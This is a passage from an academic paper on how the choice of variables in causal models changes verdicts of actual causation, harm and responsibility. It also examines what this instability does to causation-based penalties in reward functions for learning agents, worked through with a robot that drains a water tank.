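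The "at least one apt model" rule also makes the instability worse under the updated definition. If the variable for the uninstalled sneeze-operated device is permissible, one accurate model is enough to make the sneeze a cause of the door's staying shut. Requiring every apt model to agree is too strict, because if the coarse rock model is apt, Suzy's throw is never a cause by itself under the modified definition. McDonald proposes stating the background possibilities along with the verdict. That prevents unfair comparisons, but adding a variable can still change the verdict within one set of possibilities.

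### Choosing variables to get the verdict

Under all of these rules, a modeller can still pick, from the permitted variables, the ones that produce the verdict she already favours. Rosenberg and Glymour make a similar accusation about normality. They list four ways Halpern uses it, introduced one after another as counterexamples appear, and conclude that he is left with "a set of ad hoc corrections, none of them satisfactory". They say little about variables, but their strongest example shows that modellers have the same freedom in choosing them.

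A gang leader shoots someone ($X=1$), his obedient henchman shoots at the same moment ($Y=X$), and either shot would have been fatal ($Z=X\lor Y$). Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause of the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict "morally intolerable" for the gang, but accept it for a machine with the same equations, where $X$ is the component to replace. They report that Halpern endorsed the verdict on these equations in a personal communication.

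One added variable reverses the verdict on the henchman (the calculation is our own). Let $N$ be 1 if the leader's bullet kills a victim whom no other bullet has hit:

$$N=X\land\neg Y,\qquad Z=N\lor Y.$$

The extension is conservative, because $(X\land\neg Y)\lor Y$ is equivalent to $X\lor Y$. If we hold $N$ at its actual value of 0 and stop the henchman from shooting, the victim lives, so the henchman is a cause by himself. The leader is still a but-for cause.

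$N$ is hard to reject if we accept $BH$, which stands for Billy's rock hitting an intact bottle. But in the rock story we know that $BH$ was 0 because Suzy's rock got there first. Here both bullets arrive together, and the only reason to add $N$ is that the henchman then counts as a cause. Someone who adds it for that reason does with variables what Rosenberg and Glymour accuse Halpern of doing with normality.

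### The variables that Gallow's theory can ignore

J. Dmitri Gallow changes the definition instead. In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) claims that removing an inessential variable doesn't change the theory's verdicts, positive or negative. An earlier draft with almost the same abstract, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018), defines "inessential" exactly. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own analysis.

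Some variables, such as the two throws, are not influenced by any other variable in the model. Gallow calls them exogenous, but unlike Halpern's exogenous variables they can be causes, so we will call them starting variables. Removing a starting variable means replacing it with its actual value in every equation. The variable is inessential if, after this replacement, every equation can still produce every value of the variable that equation determines. If a match lights when someone strikes it in the presence of oxygen, the oxygen is inessential if it is actually present. The bolt on the magnetic door is essential, because with the bolt in place the equation $B=A\lor X_1$ keeps the door shut whatever the magnet does.

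To remove an intermediate variable, substitute its equation wherever it appears. It is inessential if

- only one variable directly influences it;
- it directly influences at most one variable;
- the variable before it does not also directly influence the variable after it;
- every remaining equation can still produce every value.

$SH$ is inessential when we add it alone to the coarse rock model, but $BH$ is essential in the fine model because two variables influence it. The fan's relay is excluded for a different reason. Gallow requires every equation in a correct model to be able to produce every value of its variable, and the relay's equation never produces 2.

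A count of influences would be easy to manipulate if it depended on how one wrote the equations. For example, one could rewrite $V=U$ as $V=U+(T-T)$ and claim that $T$ now influences $V$. In later work, Gallow rules this out by counting $T$ only if its value makes a difference to $V$.

Since $BH$ is essential, the theory's invariance does not cover the most familiar change in verdict, in which Billy's throw goes from cause to non-cause. Gallow instead says that the coarse model of a preemption story is incorrect, because it represents the two rivals as acting along paths that never meet. So this theory also relies on a rule about models to handle the case.

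### Why the theory needs default values

The invariance still asks a good deal of a definition. Take the rock model with $SH=ST$, $BH=BT\land\neg ST$ and $BS=SH\lor BH$. Billy's throw is inessential when we ask about Suzy's, so we can take it for granted, which leaves $BH=\neg ST$. Now $BH$ is inessential too, and removing it gives

$$SH=ST,\qquad BS=SH\lor\neg ST.$$

Do the same to Spohn's switch. With both batteries taken for granted, power arrives from $B$ when the switch is at 1 and from $A$ when it is at 0, so $E=S$, $D=\neg S$ and $C=E\lor D$. Removing $D$ gives

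$$E=S,\qquad C=E\lor\neg S.$$

These are the same model except for the names. By our own calculation, neither Suzy's throw nor the switch position is a cause in it under any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions. Setting $ST$ to 0 makes $\neg ST$ equal to 1, so the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed. Both events are causes in the models that still contain $BH$ and $D$. Gallow concludes that no definition relying on holding something like $BH$ at 0 can be invariant.

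The reduced equations also don't distinguish Suzy's throw from the switch's position, so a theory that counts the throw but not the position as a cause in every one of these models must use further information. Gallow marks each value of a variable as default (a state that persists if nothing interferes) or deviant (a departure from such a state). Throwing a rock and shattering are deviant, but neither position of a switch is more of a default than the other.

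Roughly, an event is then a cause if a chain of dependence leads from it to the outcome under the following conditions, which Gallow states for chains of directly connected variables:

- Each value on the chain depends on the one before. If both are deviant, with default alternatives, we look only at the equation that links them and leave its other inputs alone. Otherwise we let everything else in the model respond to the change.
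- The first and last events are deviant, with default alternatives.
- If an influence branches off the chain and rejoins it further on in a way that could cancel the effect, the events at both junctions must also be deviant.

Suzy's throw passes in both the full and the reduced model, because the bottle's shattering depends on $SH$ in its own equation, and $SH$ depends on $ST$. The switch's position fails in both because it is not deviant.

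| Starting variables taken for granted | Suzy's throw, all three Halpern–Pearl definitions | Switch position, all three | Suzy's throw, Gallow | Switch position, Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $BH$ and $D$ included | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| $BH$ and $D$ removed | not a cause | not a cause | cause | not a cause |

Gallow leaves open whether counterfactual dependence should count as a second kind of causation. Counting it adds but-for causes, such as a guard's failure to lock a door, and keeps the theory invariant.

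Even with that addition, the theory gives the common verdicts in several cases that were problems for the Halpern–Pearl definitions (the applications are our own). If survival is a default state, neither the antidote nor the assassin's restraint is by itself a cause of the victim's survival, with or without $PN$ in the model. No conservative extension could give both verdicts under the Halpern–Pearl definitions. The same is true of the bodyguard whose antidote prompts his colleague to add the poison. The magnet is not by itself a cause of the door's staying shut in any model of the alternating chain, because in every model the door stays shut if we switch the magnet off and let everything else respond.

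These results depend on which values are classified as default and which as deviant. Gallow grants that no such theory is complete without an independent account of this classification, and mostly discusses networks of neurons, where it is natural to call firing deviant and dormancy default. Values are harder to classify in the coffee example. Gallow suggests that a person's death might be the default, given that someone has poisoned the food. On that view, survival in the story of the two bodyguards would be deviant, and the antidote would count as a cause after all.

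### Claims that are never retracted

Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, replaces these conditions with rules for tracing consequences. A trace starts by changing the value of a cause and works forwards, equation by equation. It must include every deviant consequence but may leave out default ones. If it includes a default consequence, it must also include everything that follows from it until those effects come together again in a single consequence. Any event that a trace can reach is an effect of the cause.

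Starting from Suzy's throw, we trace her rock's hit, leave out the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, and reach the shattered bottle. Starting from the switch's position, which is a default, we have to trace both the arrival of power by one route and its absence on the other. Changing both together leaves the bulb lit, so the tracing stops before the lit bulb.

The 2022 rules change some verdicts. Suppose Dalton disables a museum's alarm before a burglary, and if he hadn't, Brynn would have cut the power. Dalton's act is a cause of the alarm's silence under the 2022 rules but, Gallow notes, not under the 2021 theory.

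The paper's abstract also makes a different claim about added variables. It says that the theory never retracts a causal claim when a model gains variables, though a non-cause could still become a cause. The modified definition has the same property for single events in conservative extensions. But Gallow's rules as stated don't guarantee that causal claims survive every addition, as we found by slightly changing one of Gallow's examples.

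Filipa flips a switch from right to left, and later the power comes on and lights a lamp through the left wire. Suppose the model has variables for her flip, the current in each wire and the lamp:

$$L=F,\qquad R=\neg F,\qquad I=L\lor R.$$

Flipping a switch is an event, so $F=1$ is deviant. We trace the current in the left wire, leave out the lack of current in the right one, and reach the lamp, so her flip is a cause of the light. Now add a variable $S$ for the switch's position, with $S=F$, $L=S$ and $R=\neg S$. The position is a default consequence, so we must trace both wires. Their changes cancel, and we never reach the lamp. Her flip is no longer a cause, although the extension is conservative.

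Gallow intends the second verdict, since Filipa only determined which wire the current took. The example doesn't refute the 2021 invariance claim, because $S$ influences two variables and so is not inessential. The broader 2022 claim needs a similar restriction, or a reason to call the model without $S$ incorrect. Either way, someone who wants to know whether Filipa's flip caused the light must first decide whether the model needs a variable for the switch's position.

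## A robot penalised for draining a tank: what the instability does to a causation penalty

A causal verdict has practical consequences when a designer builds it into the reward that an artificial agent learns to maximise. A causation penalty reduces that reward when the agent's action counts as a cause of a listed outcome. This is appealing because a penalty on the outcome itself would also penalise the agent for what other people and machines did. But if adding a variable to the causal model changes the verdict, it also changes the reward, and possibly what the agent does.

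### Three models of an empty tank

The tank example and all calculations about it are our own. A robot opens a valve ($R=1$) as part of a task that pays 6. A timed pump also runs ($P=1$). Either is enough to empty the water tank, and the tank empties:

$$D=R\lor P,\qquad R=P=1.$$

Causing the tank to empty costs 10. The robot can also leave the valve shut and earn 0.

The designer needs a rule for when the robot pays. It could pay 10 whenever opening the valve is a but-for cause, or whenever it is a cause under the updated definition. Or the designer could multiply the 10 by the robot's degree of responsibility, a measure that Chockler and Halpern introduced. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, define it for the modified definition as

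$$\frac{1}{|\vec X|+|\vec W|},$$

where $\vec X$ is a cause that contains the event and $\vec W$ is the set of variables that its witness holds fixed, chosen to make the total as small as possible. An event that belongs to no cause has degree 0. A but-for cause has degree 1, because its witness holds nothing fixed.

The coarse model has the same form as the disjunctive fire example, so the valve is not a but-for cause but is a cause under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, $R=1\land P=1$ is a joint cause with an empty witness, so the robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and its penalty is 5.

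Now let $RE$ mean that the robot's valve empties the tank and $PE$ that the pump does, with $D=RE\lor PE$. If the pump gets there first,

$$PE=P,\qquad RE=R\land\neg PE,$$

and if the robot does,

$$RE=R,\qquad PE=P\land\neg RE.$$

Both models are conservative extensions of the coarse model and have the form of the fine rock model. With the pump first, the robot corresponds to Billy and receives no penalty under any rule. With the robot first, it corresponds to Suzy, and its valve is a cause by itself under the modified definition, with a witness that holds $PE$ at 0, so its degree is again 1/2.

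| Robot's net reward for opening the valve | Coarse model | Pump first | Robot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Updated definition | −4 | +6 | −4 |
| Degree of responsibility, modified definition | +1 | +6 | +1 |

The but-for row is constant because no conservative extension changes a but-for verdict. But under the but-for rule, a robot that did empty the tank also goes unpenalised. The other two rules penalise that robot, and they also penalise one whose designer never recorded which event came first.

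The robot saves no water by staying away from this tank on this day, which could be used to defend the but-for penalty. But the same defence would apply to a military drone described in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). The drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and kills everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, yet few people would want the drone's designers to train it to disregard such deaths.

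The choice of definition also matters when several agents face the same penalty. Suppose a second robot replaces the pump, so that $D=R_1\lor R_2$, and each robot is offered 6 for opening its valve. Under the but-for penalty, a robot that opens its valve earns 6 if the other opens too and loses 4 if it doesn't. If each expects the other to open, both open, the tank empties and neither is penalised. Under the updated definition, opening loses 4 whatever the other robot does, so both valves stay shut. Under the responsibility rule, opening earns 1 if the other robot opens and loses 4 otherwise, so with a reward of 6, both robots still open if each expects the other to.

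### The size can change while the verdict stays the same

Suppose that the robot empties the tank first and that four backup pumps stand ready, each of which would have emptied it otherwise. Let $B_i$ mean that backup $i$ empties the tank:

$$B_i=P_i\land\neg R,\qquad D=R\lor B_1\lor B_2\lor B_3\lor B_4.$$

The valve is a cause by itself under the modified definition, but its witness has to hold all four $B_i$ at 0. That makes five variables in total, counting the valve, so the degree of responsibility is 1/5 and the robot's penalty is 2. Now add one variable, $E=B_1\lor B_2\lor B_3\lor B_4$, for "some backup emptied the tank", and write $D=R\lor E$. The witness now only has to hold $E$ at 0, so the degree rises to 1/2 and the penalty to 5, even though the extension is conservative and the valve is a cause in both models.

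A modeller can also lower the penalty. If there is again only one pump, but it empties the tank through $n$ outlets, each outlet can have its own variable, $B_i=P\land\neg R$, with $D=R\lor B_1\lor\dots\lor B_n$. In the coarse model, the robot was half responsible, as one of two parts of a joint cause. With the outlets included, the valve is a cause by itself, so the joint cause is no longer minimal. The only witness for the valve alone holds all $n$ outlets at 0, so the robot's degree of responsibility is $1/(n+1)$. With nine outlets, the penalty is 1, compared with 5 in the coarse model.

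The modified definition limits these changes. Once an event is a cause by itself, its degree can't fall in any conservative extension, because the old witness remains valid and is no larger than before. Only but-for causes have degree 1, and their status never changes, so any other event stays at 1/2 or below. The robot's net reward therefore stays between +1 and +6 in every conservative extension of the coarse tank model. If the designer raises the penalty weight from 10 to a value between 12 and 60, the robot stays away in the coarse model but opens the valve in the model with nine outlets.

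Computing the verdicts makes them depend on the variables in another way. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, note that identifying causes under the modified definition is NP-complete, and offer approximate algorithms that run in polynomial time. A designer who saved time by searching only for witnesses with at most two variables would find none for the robot with four backups, but would find one if somebody added $E$.

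The robot can even pay for an action that had nothing to do with the tank. Suppose that it leaves the valve alone and switches on a lamp ($L=1$) while the pump empties the tank. Let $N=1$ mean that nobody has fitted a device that stops the pump when the lamp is off:

$$D=P\land(L\lor N).$$

No such device exists, so the extension is conservative. Under the updated definition, the lamp is still a cause of the empty tank, for the same reason that the sneeze was a cause of the door's staying shut, and the robot's penalty is 10. Under the modified definition, $L=1\land N=1$ is a joint cause, so the penalty is 5.

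### A causation penalty that someone has built

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) proposes a Halpern–Pearl penalty for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the paper's example, Albert can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an easier, unsafe one for 20. Camping at the unsafe site burns down the forest, which reduces the reward by 100, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. The fire's equation has the same form as the tank's.

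An ordinary learner camps unsafely because a return of −80 is better than the −90 from camping safely. Herlau's agent is penalised only for causes that it could influence. When the forest burns, the algorithm lists the actual causes and estimates, as a fraction between 0 and 1, how much the agent's actions hastened each one. The agent's penalty is 100 times the largest fraction. The estimated fraction was 0.99 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. After training, the agent camped safely. Its average return was −90.0, against −80.0 for the ordinary learner, with the full penalty for the fire counted for both.

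The differences between definitions seem to matter in the tank example, although Herlau, who prints the original definition, calls them "minute" in practice. Under the modified definition, the unsafe campfire and the pyromaniac are a cause only together, so the algorithm would have to estimate how much the agent hastened a pair of events, one of which the agent cannot control. If the designer, who supplies the causal model, adds variables that make the pyromaniac's fire burn the forest first, the campfire is not a cause under any of the three definitions. The agent then expects a reward of 20 for camping unsafely and 10 for camping safely, so it should learn to camp unsafely, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

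The experiment doesn't really test cases with two sufficient causes. As Herlau describes the set-up, an episode ends when the forest burns, and the pyromaniac's variable stays at its default value of 0 unless he has already acted. If the campfire burns the forest first, that variable is therefore 0, and unsafe camping is a but-for cause in the model. A but-for penalty computed from the same model would also have applied to the agent.

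A more recent paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), studies related questions without adopting this penalty. Its agents weigh their own utility, such as a shorter journey, against a penalty for their share of responsibility for a collision. The paper measures an agent's contribution by how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. The two-robot problem matters for such agents because they choose their strategies knowing how responsibility will be assigned.

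### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Most published penalties for side effects do not use a definition of actual causation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises them as comparing the agent's effect on the world with a baseline, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. The choice of baseline matters in the tank example, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses three baselines.

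- The starting state has a full tank, so a robot that does nothing pays for what the pump did.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The pump empties the tank there too, so the robot pays nothing.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Doing nothing then never costs anything, and the agent doesn't pay repeatedly for the effects of one action.

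Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach desirable states. Turner and colleagues generalised it to attainable utility preservation, which uses a list of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a_0$ be the baseline action. In the form given by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent maximises

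$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose $\lambda=10$ and there is a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 2 if the tank ends up full and 1 if it ends up empty. If nothing can stop the pump, the goal is worth 1 whether the robot opens the valve or waits, so the robot incurs no penalty and its net reward is 6, as with the but-for test. If the robot could still switch the pump off after waiting, the goal is worth 2 after waiting and 1 after opening the valve. The penalty for opening the valve is then $10\times 1/2=5$, and the net reward is +1. This holds even if the robot would never in fact have switched off the pump, because the penalty depends on what the robot could still achieve after each action.

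Causal mechanism variables such as $RE$ and $PE$ don't appear in this formula, so adding them can't change the penalty. The designer can still change it by choosing different auxiliary goals or a different baseline. The formula also penalises the robot for saving the tank. If the robot takes its last chance to switch off the pump, the goal is worth 2, compared with 1 if it had waited. The penalty counts changes in either direction, so the robot receives a penalty of 10. A causation penalty would be zero, because the tank did not empty.

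### Harm

Beckers and colleagues build a definition of harm on a version of the modified definition that compares a particular action with a particular alternative. An action harms someone if

- the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of utility, and
- taking the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative on its own would not have led to something even worse.

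Their main example is an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, could not take over in time, so the car steers into the safety fence ($F=1$) and Bob suffers a mild injury. Doing nothing would have injured him severely. Let $C=1$ mean that the stationary car is there, and let Bob's utility $O$ be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car. Beckers and colleagues use the equations

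$$F=C,\qquad FH=F,\qquad CH=C\land\neg FH,$$

where $FH$ means that the car hits the fence and $CH$ that it hits the stationary car. If we hold $CH$ at its actual value of 0 and set $F$ to 0, the car hits nothing and Bob is unhurt. Taking an uninjured Bob as the default, steering into the fence therefore harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse.

The verdict of harm depends on the added variables $FH$ and $CH$ (this check is our own). Without them, we can hold $C$ only at 1, and changing $F$ to 0 then gives $O=0$. Bob would not have been better off under any permitted contingency if the car had not steered, so the decision to steer did not harm him. The model with $FH$ and $CH$ is a conservative extension of this one. A manufacturer fined for harm would therefore prefer the model without these variables.

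Strict harm is stable in the car example, but not when the alternative leaves the victim exactly as badly off. If the owner's default in the tank example is a full tank, opening the valve by itself strictly harms the owner in the robot-first model but does not harm the owner at all in the coarse or pump-first model. Beckers and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They think people must make the causal structure explicit to have the argument properly, not that a causal model determines a unique verdict. That is reasonable for a court, where both sides can contest the model, but an agent in training only receives a number and can't contest the model behind it.

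In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm by comparing the agent's action with a default action, such as not treating a patient. They prove that if the user's utility depends on outcomes in a certain way, some shift in the probabilities of those outcomes will lead an agent maximising that utility to do needless harm. This is an argument for penalising harm separately, however one defines it. Their definition, in its simplest form, is close to the but-for test. Under it, opening the valve does no harm if the default is to leave it shut, because the pump would empty the tank anyway.

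Beckers and colleagues object that on this view an agent that takes the default action can never do harm, not even a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues also have a more general version, which follows an action's effect along selected causal paths. Leaving out the path through the pump would make the robot's valve count as harmful again. Beckers and colleagues rightly complain that choosing the paths gives the modeller an extra degree of freedom, but their own definition allows a similar freedom through the choice of variables.

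*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm relative to the agent's own internal model. Its "causal harm gap" measures what the agent's decision would have led to in cases where a baseline decision avoided the bad outcome. With the pump running, no baseline decision keeps the tank full, so there are no such cases. Basing a penalty on the agent's internal model would also make its reward depend on its own list of variables, and training could then favour a list in which the pump always comes first.

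### Several agents acting over time

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a standard framework for several agents that each see only part of a changing situation. The framework supplies variables for the state of the world at each step and, for each agent, its observation, its action and an information state that records what it bases its decisions on. A modeller who uses it has much less freedom to choose variables than one who starts with a story about a tank.

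The modeller still has some choice of equations, because when chance plays a part, different equations can fit the same probabilities but disagree about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that this choice can greatly affect causal claims. In their experiments, they settle the choice by using only one class of models, which excludes some unintuitive counterfactuals.

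Even with the variables fixed, the size of a penalty depends on the definition of actual cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the modified definition does not account for how agents' decisions depend on one another's earlier actions, and that adding normality does not fix every case. Their own definition uses information states. They simulated the card game Goofspiel and counted how often the modified definition broke two requirements they think a definition should meet. In games with 12 actions in total, most runs had at least 13 actual causes, at least four of which broke the requirement that causes and witnesses be minimal. Correcting for both requirements changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers assigned responsibility.

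Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that an agent should not be able to reduce its responsibility by making more of its own actions redundant. Suppose there is no pump and the robot has two valves, either of which completes the task and empties the tank. If the robot opens one, that is a but-for cause, so it is penalised 10 and nets −4. If it opens both, neither opening is a but-for cause, and each has degree of responsibility 1/2. A penalty based on the highest degree among the robot's actions is then 5, so opening a valve it didn't need raises the robot's net reward to +1. The simplest repair is to treat everything the robot does as a single action, which is again a but-for cause. The methods Triantafyllou and colleagues use to assign responsibility achieve the same end, and also take into account how many causes an agent takes part in.

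*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts a measure of blame that doesn't need a witness. Part of the measure is how much the agent's decision raised the probability of the outcome, compared with an alternative decision. If the pump is certain to run, opening the valve doesn't raise the probability of an empty tank, so the robot is blameless. If the pump fails one time in ten, opening the valve raises that probability from 0.9 to 1, so this part of the measure is 0.1. This part refers only to old variables, so conservative additions can't change it. But it can't distinguish a robot that emptied the tank from one that arrived too late.

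### Fixing the list of variables

A designer could fix a list of variables before training starts. If the rule restricts witnesses to interventions on listed variables, and tests the definitions' other conditions only on those variables too, then no conservative extension of the model changes a verdict. This follows from Lemma 4.3 under all three definitions, because each verdict then amounts to a causal formula over the original variables.

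The agent can then predict its penalty, and an auditor can inspect the list. But the list determines what the penalty can distinguish. If it contains only $R$, $P$ and $D$, the robot nets −4 under the updated definition whether it emptied the tank or came second.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that the list contains both actions and the state of the tank after each step, with the pump acting first:

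$$E_1=P,\qquad E_2=E_1\lor R.$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ mean that the tank is empty after the first and second step. With these seemingly natural variables, opening the valve on an already empty tank is a cause of $E_2=1$ under the updated definition. If we set $P$ to 0, the tank ends up empty exactly when the robot opens the valve, and returning $E_1$ to its actual value of 1 still leaves $E_2=1$ when the valve is open. To excuse the robot, we also need a variable for whether water leaves through its valve in the second step, $V=R\land\neg E_1$, with $E_2=E_1\lor V$. A designer could easily leave $V$ out, because its value follows from the state of the tank and what the robot does.

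Some applications suggest which variables to include. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) analyse crashes of a simulated autonomous car. They use one variable per obstacle for whether it is present, and one for whether the car still fails in the same way. In their illustration, removing obstacles 1 and 3 together stops the car from failing in the same way, but removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing.

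That is sensible for finding out how to prevent a crash, but using the same counts to set penalties would again make the penalties depend on how the obstacles are recorded. If obstacles 1 and 3 are the smallest such set, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If obstacle 3 had been recorded as two adjacent cones, either of which could play its part alone, the set would have three members and obstacle 1's degree would fall to 1/3 (again our own calculation).

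### Excluding far-fetched witnesses

A normality ordering rules out the lamp, as it did the sneeze. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) presents a method that learns to identify causes for reinforcement learning. It suggests using causal judgements such as "I caused injury to this person" to check and enforce an agent's alignment, and warns that without normality there will be many spurious causes.

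With normality added, the robot that did empty the tank can also escape the penalty. The pump runs on a timer, so a world in which it doesn't run is atypical. The updated definition's usual witness sets $P$ to 0, so its world is not at least as normal as the actual one. The other witness holds $PE$ at 0 while the pump runs and the valve is shut, which requires a working pump that moves no water. If the ordering excludes both witnesses, the robot nets +6 in all three models, just as under the but-for test. Halpern's stability result for normality doesn't help, because it keeps non-causes from becoming causes when variables are added. Here it would keep the robot's action a non-cause even though that action emptied the tank.

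If the pump had come on through a rare fault, the world with the pump off and the valve shut would be more normal than the actual one. The rewards under the updated definition would go back to −4, +6 and −4. A robot could therefore learn to open its valve only when it has a scheduled pump as a backup.

The designer could instead take "normal" to mean "in line with the rules". Suppose the robot has orders not to open the valve, but no rule forbids leaving the pump off. Then a world with the valve shut and the pump off is more normal than the actual world, where the robot broke a rule, so the robot is penalised again unless the pump emptied the tank first. This seems to me the better reading for a penalty, since the purpose is to enforce rules. But someone has to write down the rules before the definition can produce a verdict, and a designer who has done that could often penalise breaking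 the rule directly.

When Yaacov, Blake and Chockler explain predictions about business processes, they consider only alternative sequences of events that the process could produce, a restriction in the spirit of normality. In the robot-first model, this rules out the modified definition's witness for the valve, just as an ordering that respects the equations ruled out the one for Suzy. The joint cause remains if some context has the valve shut and the pump off. In that case the robot nets +1 whether it came first or second, because the restriction also removes the witness that made the pump a cause on its own when the pump came first.

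### Taking the worst verdict over several models

A cautious designer might compute the verdict in several models and base the penalty on the worst verdict. With the three models in the table, draining the tank would net the robot −4 under the updated definition, so it stays away from the valve. It gives up 6 even though the pump empties the tank anyway, a loss the designer may accept for the sake of caution.

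This works only with a short list of models. Suppose the designer included every conservative extension, to avoid depending on anyone's choice of variables. Under the updated definition, any event $X=x$ that happened on an occasion when the tank emptied would then count as a cause of the emptying, because one of the extensions adds a variable $N$ like the one for the lamp's missing device. The context fixes $N$ at 1, and $D$ follows its old equation except that it is 0 if $N=0$ and $X\neq x$.

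The same construction makes leaving the valve shut a cause, so whenever the tank empties, the worst verdict is "cause" whatever the robot does, even if it does nothing. If the pump runs, opening the valve earns $6-10=-4$ and staying away earns $0-10=-10$, so the robot opens the valve. The causation penalty has become a plain penalty on the outcome, the kind of reward from which Herlau's ordinary learner learned to burn down the forest. The responsibility rule has the same problem, because every action then has a degree of responsibility of at least 1/2 when the tank empties.

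So someone has to choose the models, and could also assign each one a probability. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents with probabilistic beliefs over several causal models, some of which may leave out relevant variables. To apply this to the tank, let $q$ be the probability that the robot would empty the tank first, and $1-q$ the probability that the pump would. The expected reward for opening the valve under the updated definition is $6-10q$, so the robot opens it if $q$ is below 0.6. Using probabilities is less extreme than taking the worst verdict, and new evidence can change $q$.

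But the robot may never get that evidence. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it. The tribe has never missed a day, so nothing it sees contradicts the belief. A robot that starts with $q=0.7$ leaves the valve shut every day, and every day the pump empties the tank, as both models predict when the valve is shut. If $q$ is too high, the robot will keep giving up the 6 until someone else measures whether its valve or the pump would empty the tank first.
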